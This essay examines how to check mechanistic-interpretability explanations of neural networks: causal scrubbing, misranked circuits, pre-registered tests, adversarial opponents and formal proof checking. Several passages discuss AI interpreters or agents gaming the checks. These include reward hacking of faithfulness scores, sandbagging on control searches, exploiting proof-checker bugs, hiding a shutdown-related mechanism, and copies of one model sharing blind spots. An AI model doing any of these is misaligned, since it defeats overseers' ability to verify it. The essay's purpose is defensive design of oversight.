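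An interpreter can make this choice openly and still end up with an easier test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, because such models have smaller circuits. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, with each part outside the circuit set to that part's average activation. They acknowledged that their circuits didn't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early results, resampling only the parts they called irrelevant was a much harder test to pass than averaging them.

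Gao and colleagues defended their use of averages by arguing that unusual activations should hurt a circuit much more often than help it, and they checked that the model did badly when they deleted the circuit. They also rejected swapping activations between two paired prompts, which gave good scores more easily. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so this method missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. They still concluded that full confidence would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

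They also ran a large search, retuning the pruning for every combination of model and task with 256 runs each, and the results improved dramatically towards the end. This is a sensible way to find small circuits, but a checker would want to test the winning circuit on inputs not used in the tuning.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

New inputs would not help if the score itself ranks circuits wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this happens. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither benefited from containing more of the model. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, using the KL divergence between its outputs and the full model's. Then they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 held-out prompts. For the task about years, they instead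 measured how often it gave a correct later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the held-out prompts.

They first took 14 known circuits, swapped some of their components for others at random, and compared the results. When they filled in the missing parts by resampling, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. The score can therefore rank circuits wrongly even when no one is searching for a wrong ranking.

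Next they ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task. Two of them, EAP and EAP-IG, use gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that seem unnecessary, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. The table gives the results for the four tasks on ordinary language models:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked, resampling | Pairs misranked, averages | Pairs misranked, zeros | Average held-out loss when misranked, resampling |
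|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Under resampling, which causal scrubbing also uses, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The losses in the last column are small, though. Each held-out result comes from 100 prompts with three replacement inputs each, so one percentage point is about three runs out of 300. Geng and colleagues counted a pair as misranked however small the difference was, so some of these cases are probably noise. Others clearly matter, because in the experiment with random changes, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling on the same four tasks had losses of at least 5 points.

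The held-out measure isn't neutral either. A circuit needs some input from the rest of the model to run, so Geng and colleagues used resampling to supply it here too. This may be part of why scores based on averages and zeros look worse in the table, since they use a different ablation from the held-out measure. The measure also counts matching answers, while the score compares whole probability distributions, and two circuits can differ on one but not the other. Geng and colleagues say that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its actual mechanism.

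They think that many wrong rankings come from the replaced signals. The parts inside the circuit receive inputs they would not normally get, and one circuit may perform better than another on those inputs for reasons unrelated to the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the held-out gap was at least half a point and the score was wrong on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. This reversed the ranking on both the search prompts and the held-out prompts in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling.

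This is good evidence that replaced signals contribute to the problem. But all 100 pairs were already misranked, so a checker can't infer from the 96 reversals how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. The experiment also has a small selection effect. When the researchers restored only about 5% of the groups of connections, they found a fix for 72 pairs on the search prompts, but it worked on new prompts for only 60.

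Geng and colleagues tested circuits rather than full causal scrubbing hypotheses. But causal scrubbing also runs the claimed parts of a network on a mix of replaced inputs, so the same fault could well affect it.

### Training an AI system on the score

So far the searches have been ordinary optimisation. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an AI agent to remove connections from GPT-2 step by step. The agent starts from 3,000 connections that a separate method picked out as important from about 32,000. It gets a reward for each connection it removes and a large penalty if the remaining circuit's faithfulness score drops below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven new ones. For each behaviour, the agent produced sixteen circuits, and Khadka kept the most faithful.

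An agent with this reward might learn to find circuits that merely score well, which would be a case of reward hacking. Khadka ran three checks for that on the seven new behaviours:

- **Recovery of known parts.** The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had identified, across the six behaviours for which such a list existed.
- **Necessity.** When Khadka removed the circuit from the model, the faithfulness of what remained was close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.04.
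- **Specificity.** Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00.

These results make it unlikely that the agent found nonsense, but they are weaker evidence that its circuits are good explanations. The circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections among fewer than 160 components, so they could include most of the known parts along with many that don't belong, and the recovery check doesn't count the extras. In a separate comparison, ACDC reached the same faithfulness target with a smaller circuit for nine of the ten behaviours, which suggests that the agent's circuits did contain extras. A random set of a few hundred connections is also easy to beat, because it rarely forms a working path through the model. And the recovery check works only for behaviours that people have already explained, though a checker would need it most for unexplained ones.

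Other AI agents already carry out the whole research cycle. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a hypothesis about a network, another runs experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks the result. If the result isn't reliable and robust, a fourth agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment, and the cycle starts again. Repeating the cycle until a result holds up is sensible, but it also selects the best of many tries. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that such systems can seem to agree with human explanations while deeper problems with the evaluation go unnoticed.

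No published study appears to have let an AI agent tune its hypotheses to a causal scrubbing score, so nobody knows how quickly one would find the method's faults, but related work gives reason for concern. Explaining a neural network is an open-ended research task, and *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents exploited the metrics of such tasks about ten times as often as those of narrowly specified programming tasks, without any instruction to do so.

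### Fixing the test before the search

Researchers in other fields, such as medicine, deal with selection by settling the details of a test before they see the results. A checker can do the same:

1. Before seeing any hypothesis, write down the behaviour, the metric (including one that looks at each example), the type of ablation, the baseline that counts as 0% and the pass mark.
2. Set the number of hypotheses that the interpreter may submit.
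3. Let the interpreter explore freely on its own data, then submit a complete hypothesis.
4. Score the submission on final inputs that the interpreter has never seen, and reply only "pass" or "fail".
5. Divide the acceptable error rate by the number of submissions allowed.

The last step is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total error rate by the number of submissions. With a total error rate of 5% and 20 submissions, each one has to pass a test that a false hypothesis would pass by luck only 0.25% of the time. The chance that any of 20 independent false hypotheses passes is then 1 − 0.9975^20, or 4.9%, instead of the 64% it would be if each were tested at 5%. If the noise is normal and the checker keeps the same safety margin, the test needs about 2.9 times as many inputs with 20 submissions as with one, and about 5.6 times as many with 1,000.

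*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends this correction for causal tests of explanations, because its guarantees hold only for one quantity that the researcher named beforehand. One alternative it suggests is to stop testing candidates once they are clearly behind. It also advises researchers to report both the raw estimate and the corrected interval, so that readers can see how much the selection matters.

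The checker needs to correct only for the number of hypotheses submitted, not for the number the interpreter tried in private. However many hypotheses the interpreter tries, it can't select one for scoring well by chance on inputs it has never seen. The checker couldn't enforce a limit on private tries anyway if the interpreter has its own copy of the network.

Replying only "pass" or "fail" limits how much the interpreter can adapt its hypotheses to the final inputs. If five submissions are allowed and the first pass ends the process, the interpreter sends each new hypothesis only after hearing that all the earlier ones failed. It could have written all five in advance, so a correction for five is enough. If the checker instead returns a whole percentage from 0 to 100, the second submission can depend on which of 101 replies came back, and the third on which of 10,201 pairs of replies. The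 interpreter can then gradually tune its hypothesis to the final inputs, and a correction for five is no longer enough. A checker who wants to give detailed feedback can draw new inputs for every submission.

This procedure has drawbacks for an honest interpreter. An interpreter who is told only "fail" doesn't learn what to repair, and the metric that seemed right at the start may turn out to suit the behaviour badly. The checker can change the metric, but then has to retest the submission on new inputs.

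### Comparing the winner with the right rivals

A common reference point for a pass mark is a random circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* requires a circuit to be more faithful than 90% of random circuits, a threshold the researchers set beforehand. They tested published circuits against random ones of various sizes. The circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John and the one for predicting later years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so these two are clearly not arbitrary pieces of GPT-2.

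The same researchers also devised three strict tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether the rest of the model still carries information about the task once the circuit is removed, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. Two circuits deliberately built into small models behaved as expected. Among four circuits from trained models, the one for induction passed two tests, the one for function documentation passed one, and the other two passed none. About half the connections in the later-year circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction in the test for unnecessary connections, since a circuit with hundreds of connections gives hundreds of chances for a false alarm.

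A checker should be careful with the first two strict tests. A circuit passes them when the data show no significant problem, so almost any circuit would pass with few inputs. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study how often a bad circuit passes. If the checker doesn't trust the interpreter, the burden of proof should be reversed, so that a circuit fails when there is too little data.

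Beating random circuits is also too easy a test for a circuit that won a search. If an interpreter draws 20 random circuits and keeps the most faithful, that circuit has an 88% chance of being among the top 10% of random circuits. A fair test compares the winner of the real search with the winners of equally long searches in which there was nothing to find.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) made such a comparison in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing different numbers of two symbols and looked for the attention heads through which the counts affect its choice between two words. They shortlisted 192 of the model's 384 heads, narrowed these to 48, and then built a set from the 48 by adding one head at a time until the set was good enough or had 12 heads. With that many choices, some set of heads might look important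 by chance.

To find out, they took pairs of prompts with a high and a low count and randomly swapped the labels "high" and "low" in about half of them, so that the labels meant nothing. They then reran the entire search on the scrambled data, including the shortlist and the rule for when to stop, and did this 99 times. None of the 99 winners did as well as the real one, so the p-value is (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials can give. The choices within the search need no further correction, because every scrambled trial allowed the same choices.

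This comparison worked for only one of the four ways Li and colleagues arranged the symbols. The other three always produce the same prompt for a given count, so there were too few different pairs to scramble. A significant result shows that the search found more than it would have with meaningless labels. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the heads they found are the only mechanism, or that the description of what those heads do is right.

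The method takes much more computation, since the checker has to run 100 searches instead of one. The checker also has to be able to rerun the search. This is easy with a fixed program, but an AI interpreter might recognise the scrambled data and try less hard on it, which would make its real result look better by comparison. To rely on this safeguard, the checker has to run the search without the interpreter's cooperation or disguise which trial is the real one.

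### What a fixed test cannot repair

All of these corrections guard only against hypotheses that pass by luck. In the earlier example of the sum with an offset, the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, and it would do so on any large sample, including one the checker had held back. Dividing the error rate by 20 or by 1,000 would not make it fail.

A test with a known fault can even be worse if it is set in advance and made public, because the interpreter then knows exactly what to aim for and can search in private for as long as it likes. The checker should therefore choose the metric and look for faults in it before the first submission, for example by trying it on networks whose workings are known.

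Requiring a hypothesis to do well on several scores helps somewhat. Besides the KL divergence, Geng and colleagues used two scores that measure how strongly the circuit favours the correct answers. Across all three types of ablation, the KL score alone misranked about 29% of the pairs of discovered circuits on the four language-model tasks. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in only 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), but a checker would be most confident in these wrong rankings because the scores agree.

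A checker can also publish a list of scores and ablations in advance, then pick from it at random after the interpreter has submitted a hypothesis. The interpreter can't tune the hypothesis to the faults of one score without knowing which score will count. It can still exploit faults that all the scores share, as in the earlier sin(x) example, where no comparison of outputs reveals the omission.

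## Letting an opponent amend the hypothesis or choose the swaps

A test fixed in advance has the same blind spots for every hypothesis. An opponent, a second party who tries to expose faults in the interpreter's explanation, can look for the particular blind spot that one hypothesis relies on. In the appendix to its original post, Redwood Research proposed letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis. It gave most of the credit for the idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on formal explanations of neural networks.

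In this proposal, called adversarial validation, the checker scrubs the network under the interpreter's hypothesis, then again under the amended one. If the score changes a lot, the interpreter left out something that matters.

The Redwood team wanted an opponent because they doubted that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They guessed that the problem is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible for large networks. They also thought of explanations as arguments that later arguments can overturn. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), from ARC, contrasts such arguments with proofs, which bring a reader closer to the truth no matter who supplies them. Someone who picks these arguments adversarially can reliably make an estimate worse than a naive guess.

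For example, suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half equal to 1 and half equal to −1. Someone who knows nothing about the terms estimates 0, which is correct. An interpreter then reveals 100 terms, all equal to 1, and the estimate rises to 100 even though everything the interpreter revealed is true. An opponent who reveals 100 terms equal to −1 brings the estimate back to 0.

### What an added detail can expose

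In Redwood Research's own examples of false hypotheses, the score is too high because the hypothesis ignores something that would lower it. The team argued that an opponent could fix every example by pointing out what the hypothesis ignores. This argument holds for the earlier cases, although nobody seems to have published the calculations.

In the invented example about Mary and John, an interpreter who mentions only the copying heads gets a score of 3 for "Mary", the same as the intact network. When the opponent adds the negative heads, the score drops to 2, and the interpreter has to explain the missing 1.

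The hypothesis that split its noise in two and left out b had a loss of 1, the same as the intact network. If the opponent requires both halves to come from the same input, the noise contributes 1 again instead of 0.5, and the loss rises to 1.5. In the real parenthesis network, an opponent can likewise ask for the four parts of head 2.1's input to come from one string.

The Redwood appendix therefore recommends letting each side ask for terms to be drawn together, with separate draws as the default. That default also exposes the omission in sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), because the interpreter can restore the cancellation only by asking for the two ignored terms to be drawn together, and this request tells the checker that they are related.

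Ordinary causal scrubbing doesn't use separate draws for all of a node's unimportant inputs, because the procedure would then depend on how the network is divided into components. Anyone can split one component into two or ten pieces, and each piece would then get its own draw.

### Two definitions of a join

To run the amended test, the checker needs a rule for combining the two hypotheses. The combination is called a join, and the Redwood appendix defines it in two ways, which it treats as equivalent.

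The simpler definition treats a hypothesis as a list of permitted swaps. The join permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. An opponent can therefore forbid swaps that the interpreter allowed but can't add new ones.

The other definition joins the two interpretation graphs. The checker first gives them the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary, and makes sure every node in the network has a partner. Each node of the joined interpretation then holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis.

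In the toy network from the original write-up, the interpreter says that node A records whether a number is above 3. If the opponent says that A records whether it is above 5, the joined node holds both answers and has three possible values: "neither", "above 3 only" and "above both". The checker may still replace an 8 with a 6, but no longer with a 4. If the real threshold is 5, the loss caused by replacing 8 with 4 disappears, and this improvement counts against the interpreter's original claim.

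### The worst join is not the worst swap

Ordinary causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at random. The Redwood team proved that this gives the most random mixture of inputs that their constraints allow, but that mixture isn't always the most damaging one.

In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris argued that if a hypothesis is true, any set of permitted swaps should preserve the output, so the checker could just as well look for the set that makes the hypothesis look worst. Shlegeris thought this was equivalent to letting an opponent choose a second hypothesis and scrubbing the join.

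A member of Scheurer's team replied that an adversarial version would avoid the main failures in their post, because cancellation can be hidden in an average loss but not in the maximum loss. Another commenter pointed out that this maximum-loss test differs from Shlegeris's. A checker could replace a whole group of supposedly equivalent values with the single most damaging one, which no join can do.

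A join only sorts the inputs into smaller groups. Within each group, the checker still draws at random, so A replaces B as often as B replaces A. But an opponent who chooses individual swaps can use the harmful direction and leave out the helpful one.

The checker now has three main tests: the random average over all permitted swaps, the worst join, and the worst permitted swap for each input. A fourth, suggested by the commenter, uses one replacement for a whole group and is slightly weaker than choosing one for each input separately. The table applies these tests to the three examples of misleading averages. The last three rows are calculated from the definitions, not measured in published experiments. "Worst" means the highest loss in the first two examples and the lowest score in the hash game.

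| Test | XOR (loss) | Sum with offset (loss) | Hash game (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Random average | 0.5 | 2 | 2.625 |
| Worst join | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Worst single replacement for each group | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Worst swap for each input | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |

Only the last test gives a result different from the intact network's in all three cases.

### XOR: half of the truth is more useful than all of it

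In the XOR example, the network returns the first bit and the interpreter claims that it returns the second. The network is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11. The interpreter's hypothesis puts inputs with the same second bit in one group, and an opponent can split either group, both or neither:

| When the opponent keeps the first bit | Groups of interchangeable inputs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
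| Never | 00 with 10; 01 with 11 | 0.5 |
| Only when the second bit is 0 | 00; 10; 01 with 11 | 0.25 |
| Only when the second bit is 1 | 00 with 10; 01; 11 | 0.75 |
| Always | 00; 10; 01; 11 | 0.5 |

If the opponent keeps the first bit when the second is 0, the network stays right on 00 and 10, with a loss of 0 on each. The other two inputs still swap with each other and average a loss of 0.5, so the overall loss is 0.25. If the opponent keeps the first bit when the second is 1, the network stays wrong on 01 and 11, with a loss of 1 on each, and the overall loss is 0.75. Either change shows that the first bit matters.

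An opponent who gives a complete description of the network won't expose this fault, because the full join restores the intact network and its loss of 0.5. The opponent has to break the cancellation by adding the missing fact for only some of the inputs. A checker who asks the opponent for a better explanation and compares only the two final scores would therefore miss the fault.

If the checker picks the worst swap for each input, it replaces 00 with 10 and 10 with 00, which makes both answers wrong, and leaves 01 and 11 alone because their answers are already wrong. The loss is 1. The commenter's version fails here because it gives every input in a group the same replacement. The network then gives the same answer for both inputs in the group, but one correct answer is 0 and the other is 1, so the loss stays at 0.5.

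### The hash game: one missing detail

In the hash game, the false hypothesis let the checker replace hard games with easy ones whose guesses happened to be correct. The opponent only has to add the game mode to the hypothesis. The checker then swaps easy games with easy games that have the same guess, and these score 0.5 on average. It swaps hard games with hard games, in which the network always answers "I don't know", and these score 0. The overall average score falls from 2.625 to 0.25.

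No other amendment can lower it further, because mixing the two modes always gains more in the hard games than it loses in the easy ones.

Letting an opponent amend the hypothesis also catches the more dangerous version, in which the interpreter hides the gain by leaving out a real mechanism. Adding the game mode to the hypothesis removes the 2.375 points that came from the swaps, so the score no longer matches the intact network's.

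Choosing the worst swap gives an average score of −0.25. Hard games score 0. In easy games, a correct guess becomes "I don't know" and scores 0, while a wrong guess stays and scores −1, so the easy average is −0.5. The hypothesis is badly wrong, yet the overall score is only half a point below the intact network's, so a worst-case score doesn't necessarily measure how false a hypothesis is.

### The sum with an offset: no join can help

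In this example, the network adds up a list and then adds 2, while the interpreter claims that the last number, 1 or −1, doesn't matter. After a swap, the error is

2 + new last number − old last number

The error is 0, 2 or 4, so it always equals the absolute error. Any join sorts the lists into groups and draws replacements from within each group. In each group, the new last numbers have the same distribution as the old ones, so their averages cancel and the average error is exactly 2.

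For example, suppose the opponent keeps the last number whenever the list starts with an even digit. Those lists always have an error of 2. The other lists have errors of 0, 2, 2 and 4 with equal chance, which also average 2. Any other condition gives the same result.

The reply from Scheurer's team is right about the worst swap but wrong if it refers to joins. For lists that end in 1, the most damaging swap leaves the last number alone and gives an error of 2. For lists that end in −1, it replaces the last number with 1 and gives an error of 4. The average error of 3 reveals the fault, but the change on each example had already revealed it without an opponent.

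### What worst-case tests do to honest explanations

A search for the worst swap can produce a high loss by chance as easily as by exposing a fault in the hypothesis. The earlier network outputs a + b plus unrelated noise with variance 1, and the honest hypothesis is that a and b matter and the noise doesn't. The network's average loss is 1 before and after scrubbing. If the noise is normally distributed and the opponent may choose the most damaging value in the dataset, the loss is typically about 7 with 100 inputs to choose from, about 16 with 10,000, and about 25 with a million, even though the hypothesis is equally good in all three cases.

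The worst join is a fairer test of this hypothesis. No matter how the opponent groups the inputs, the replacement noise has the same overall distribution, so the loss stays at 1. For the false hypothesis that split the noise and left out b, the loss rises from 1 to 1.5. In this example, a join distinguishes noise from a missing mechanism, while comparing the outputs one by one did not.

Published circuits show the same difficulty. The closest thing to a working worst-swap test comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who ranked swaps by how far the circuit's output moved from the model's. Their worst pairs for the sentences about Mary and John revealed a real gap. But for the circuit that predicts later years, the worst cases had a simple cause that they say one could have predicted. After a year such as 1794, only a few two-digit endings are possible, while after 1701 nearly all are. A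 replacement from a sentence with an early year like 1701 therefore spreads the circuit's predictions over many more years, so its output diverges widely from the model's even if the top answer stays the same.

A member of Scheurer's team warned that the maximum is less smooth than the average and less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is. The maximum can depend on a single input, so a better explanation may not score any better until it accounts for that input. A high percentile is a reasonable compromise if the checker also reads the worst examples.

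*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces the single interchange intervention accuracy with a more informative record of which pairs of inputs can exchange their values successfully. It uses this record to find regions of the input space where the explanation is fully faithful. For the sum with an offset, swaps would succeed between two lists ending in 1 or two lists ending in −1, but fail between mixed pairs. A checker could use these two groups to identify the number that the interpreter left out. However, the record grows quickly, since 1,000 inputs make 499,500 pairs.

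### The opponent can cherry-pick too

The opponent can also object to a correct hypothesis. Suppose a network's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, and the interpreter says so. Answers and labels are each 0 or 1 equally often, so the loss is 0.5 with or without swaps. The opponent then lists all the inputs on which the network happens to be wrong and asks the checker to exempt them from swaps.

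The loss on that half of the inputs stays at 1. The other half, which the network got right, are swapped among themselves, and their loss averages 0.5. The average loss over all inputs is 0.75, the same as in the XOR example, but here the interpreter hasn't overlooked any mechanism.

The checker can apply the same rules to the opponent as to the interpreter. The opponent has to state the amendment as a rule that uses neither the label nor the network's own output, and the checker tests it on new inputs. The rule "keep the first bit when the second is 1" still raises the loss on those inputs. An amendment that only lists old mistakes has no effect, because none of the new inputs are on the list.

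A similar problem arises in ARC's work on formal arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses scoring arguments to favour short explanations over exhaustive calculation. According to the paper, such scoring is likely to help in the search for good arguments but unlikely to stop cherry-picked ones from misleading the estimator.

### Letting the opponent choose swaps without biasing the average

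Checking every combination of swaps is rarely possible. The full parenthesis hypothesis mixes up to 51 inputs in one pass, and even two candidates for each would give 2^51 combinations, or about 2 quadrillion. The opponent has to search selectively, so the average over the swaps it tries would be misleadingly bad.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes a way to let an opponent choose some of the swaps and still get a valid average. The checker first sets a probability for each swap. It might then, for example, draw swaps with these probabilities in 70% of the tests and let the opponent choose in the other 30%. It multiplies each result by the swap's preset probability divided by its probability under the mixed procedure.

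Suppose one swap in 1,000 fails and the opponent knows which kind. Failing swaps now make up 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 = 30.07% of the tests, so the checker sees one after about three tests instead of 1,000. Each failing swap gets a weight of 0.001/0.3007, or about 0.0033, so the estimated failure rate is still 0.1% on average. The opponent may learn from earlier results but has to commit to its method of choosing before it sees the next result.

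In an experiment on handwritten digits, this procedure took 131 tests instead of 64 to certify that one simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, but it was more useful for finding failures. The results also depended heavily on the agreed swaps. The same simplified network agreed with the original an estimated 99% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when the chance was 50%.

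The procedure makes only the average trustworthy, and gains on some examples can still cancel losses on others within it. A checker should therefore apply the procedure to the size of the change on each example, regardless of direction.

For small networks, a verification program can take the opponent's place. Hadad and colleagues fed one image to a circuit and took the activations for the rest of the network from a second input, which could lie anywhere in a continuous region. The program then had to prove that no second input in that region could move the circuit's output too far from the network's.

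Circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements met this standard only 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset and method. Circuits found with a proof at each step all met it and were about the same size, but each took about 90 minutes to find on CIFAR-10.

### Rewrites that cannot be merged

A join assumes that both parties are using the same graph. But causal scrubbing lets each of them redraw the graph in any way that preserves the network's outputs, so their two graphs may be incompatible.

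Suppose a network adds four numbers, w, x, y and z. The interpreter draws it as (w + x) + (y + z) and makes a claim about the node that holds w + x. The opponent draws it as (w + y) + (x + z) and makes a claim about the node that holds w + y. Both drawings give the right total on every input. The interpreter's hypothesis permits certain swaps of w + x. The opponent's graph has no such node, so the opponent's hypothesis neither permits nor forbids those swaps, and the rule "permit a swap only if both hypotheses permit it" does not clearly apply.

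The checker could compute the total both ways and take the average, which is another valid redrawing. Each party's swaps would then move the output only half as far, and false claims would look less harmful than they are.

In 2022, the Redwood team called this the main failure of their proposal and a "pretty bad problem", because redrawing the network seemed very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it. A related difficulty arises in the generalised version of causal scrubbing, where a hypothesis gives each swap a weight instead of allowing or forbidding it. If the interpreter gives a swap a weight of 0.6 and the opponent gives it 0.5, the combined weight could be the smaller of the two, 0.5, or their product, 0.3. The team saw several options for combining hypotheses and no obvious reason to prefer one.

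Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* still described finding an estimator that merges arguments reasonably as an important and difficult open problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC has since reported about 15 months of progress that earlier public accounts don't reflect. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* who had returned to ARC wrote that the group had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025 to most of the questions raised there. But in *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director still describes building techniques to find mechanistic explanations as the main task for the following six months. There appears to be no published method for joining incompatible rewrites of a network.

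No one appears to have published an implementation of the join test, even for compatible graphs. Shlegeris later wrote that causal scrubbing had seen little follow-up, partly because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes researchers' explanations look bad. Adding an opponent would make the method harder to implement and the explanations look worse.

A checker can avoid the merging problem by fixing one graph for both sides before the interpreter submits anything. Each party may split a node into smaller parts but not regroup parts from different nodes. In the example with four numbers, the fixed graph could have w, x, y and z as separate nodes that feed the total directly. That would exclude both parties' claims, including any true ones, because the graph would have no node for w + x or w + y.

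## What still has to be trusted after a pass

When an opponent finds no fault in an explanation, it may be true, or the opponent may have missed something. Mathematicians can now check a claim from a source far more capable than they are with much less doubt, so their method is a useful standard.

### A check that needs very little trust

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

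Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, which would be impossible in a day. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve the proof, so a checker doesn't need to trust Claude, Alpöge or most of Lean's own code.

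The kernel could still have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but built con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did a second checker of this kind and several independent programs.

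Human understanding of the proof lagged behind the machine check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a second kernel had checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on by 21 November. A day later, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

Software can check everything about a formal proof except whether its statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI had recently released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check, because experts had already vetted its statement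 in Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Neither property is very useful alone, because a check that rejects everything is sound and a check that accepts everything is complete.

Lean's kernel is meant to be sound, and con-leche is provably sound if set theory is consistent. Neither is complete, because a true theorem fails until somebody supplies a proof. Causal scrubbing has roughly the opposite strengths, since a true hypothesis should pass, apart from sampling noise, but many false ones can pass too.

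For a checker who doesn't trust the interpreter, soundness matters more than accepting every true explanation. Rejecting a true explanation wastes work, but accepting a false one may lead somebody to deploy a network they misunderstand.

### Why explanations are harder to check than proofs

Redwood Research expects that later arguments can overturn an explanation, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers afterwards. For example, an account of only the heads that copy "Mary" can be right at every step, so checking the steps would not reveal the heads that work against the copying.

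The team guessed but didn't prove that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient general method. A simple construction makes this plausible. Suppose a network takes 300 yes-or-no inputs, and one neuron fires only if the inputs satisfy a long list of logical conditions. If the interpreter claims that this neuron never fires, the checker has to find out whether any of the 2^300 possible inputs meets all the conditions, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

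The construction doesn't settle the conjecture, because causal scrubbing tests averages over a dataset. A neuron that fires on one input in 2^300 has no measurable effect on an average, so the checker could ignore it.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that a related problem is hard. Deciding whether a small set of input values is enough to fix a network's decision with a given probability, when the other values vary, is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains every problem in NP and probably harder ones. Even finding a set reasonably close to the smallest is infeasible unless P = NP. However, this result is about finding important inputs, while a checker has to test claims about a network's internal parts.

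Hardness results also describe the worst case. Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out an efficient method that works for all networks. A checker might still be able to efficiently check many real networks, or networks designed to be easy to check. For example, one of Hadad and colleagues' circuit searches involves solving an NP-complete problem, and they note that modern solvers often handle it efficiently.

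### What each safeguard leaves to trust

Even with fresh inputs and a score fixed in advance, the checker has to trust that the inputs expose the explanation's faults, including rare ones, and that the score measures what matters. For example, an explanation might omit a mechanism that acts only when a user asks the model to help shut it down. Omitting this mechanism would barely change the average loss on ordinary text, even though the checker may care about it most.

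An opponent can help with both problems, but then the checker has to trust the opponent.

The checker still has to trust the opponent's ability to find faults. Ability equal to the interpreter's may not be enough, because the opponent has to search for a hidden trigger phrase that the interpreter may already know. Adding opponents helps only if they miss different faults. Two independent opponents that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4%, but two copies of one AI model with the same blind spots may still miss 20%. The problem is worse if the interpreter is another copy, because the opponents may then overlook the same faults the interpreter did.

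An opponent that reports no fault may not have looked hard. The checker can test this by mixing in hypotheses with planted faults. If the opponent finds all of 20 planted faults, the checker can be 95% confident that the opponent misses fewer than 14% of faults like these. Getting that figure below 1% takes about 300 planted faults, and the opponent must find them all. But a weaker checker can only plant the kinds of fault it can think of, and an opponent that recognises the hypotheses with planted faults can search only those carefully.

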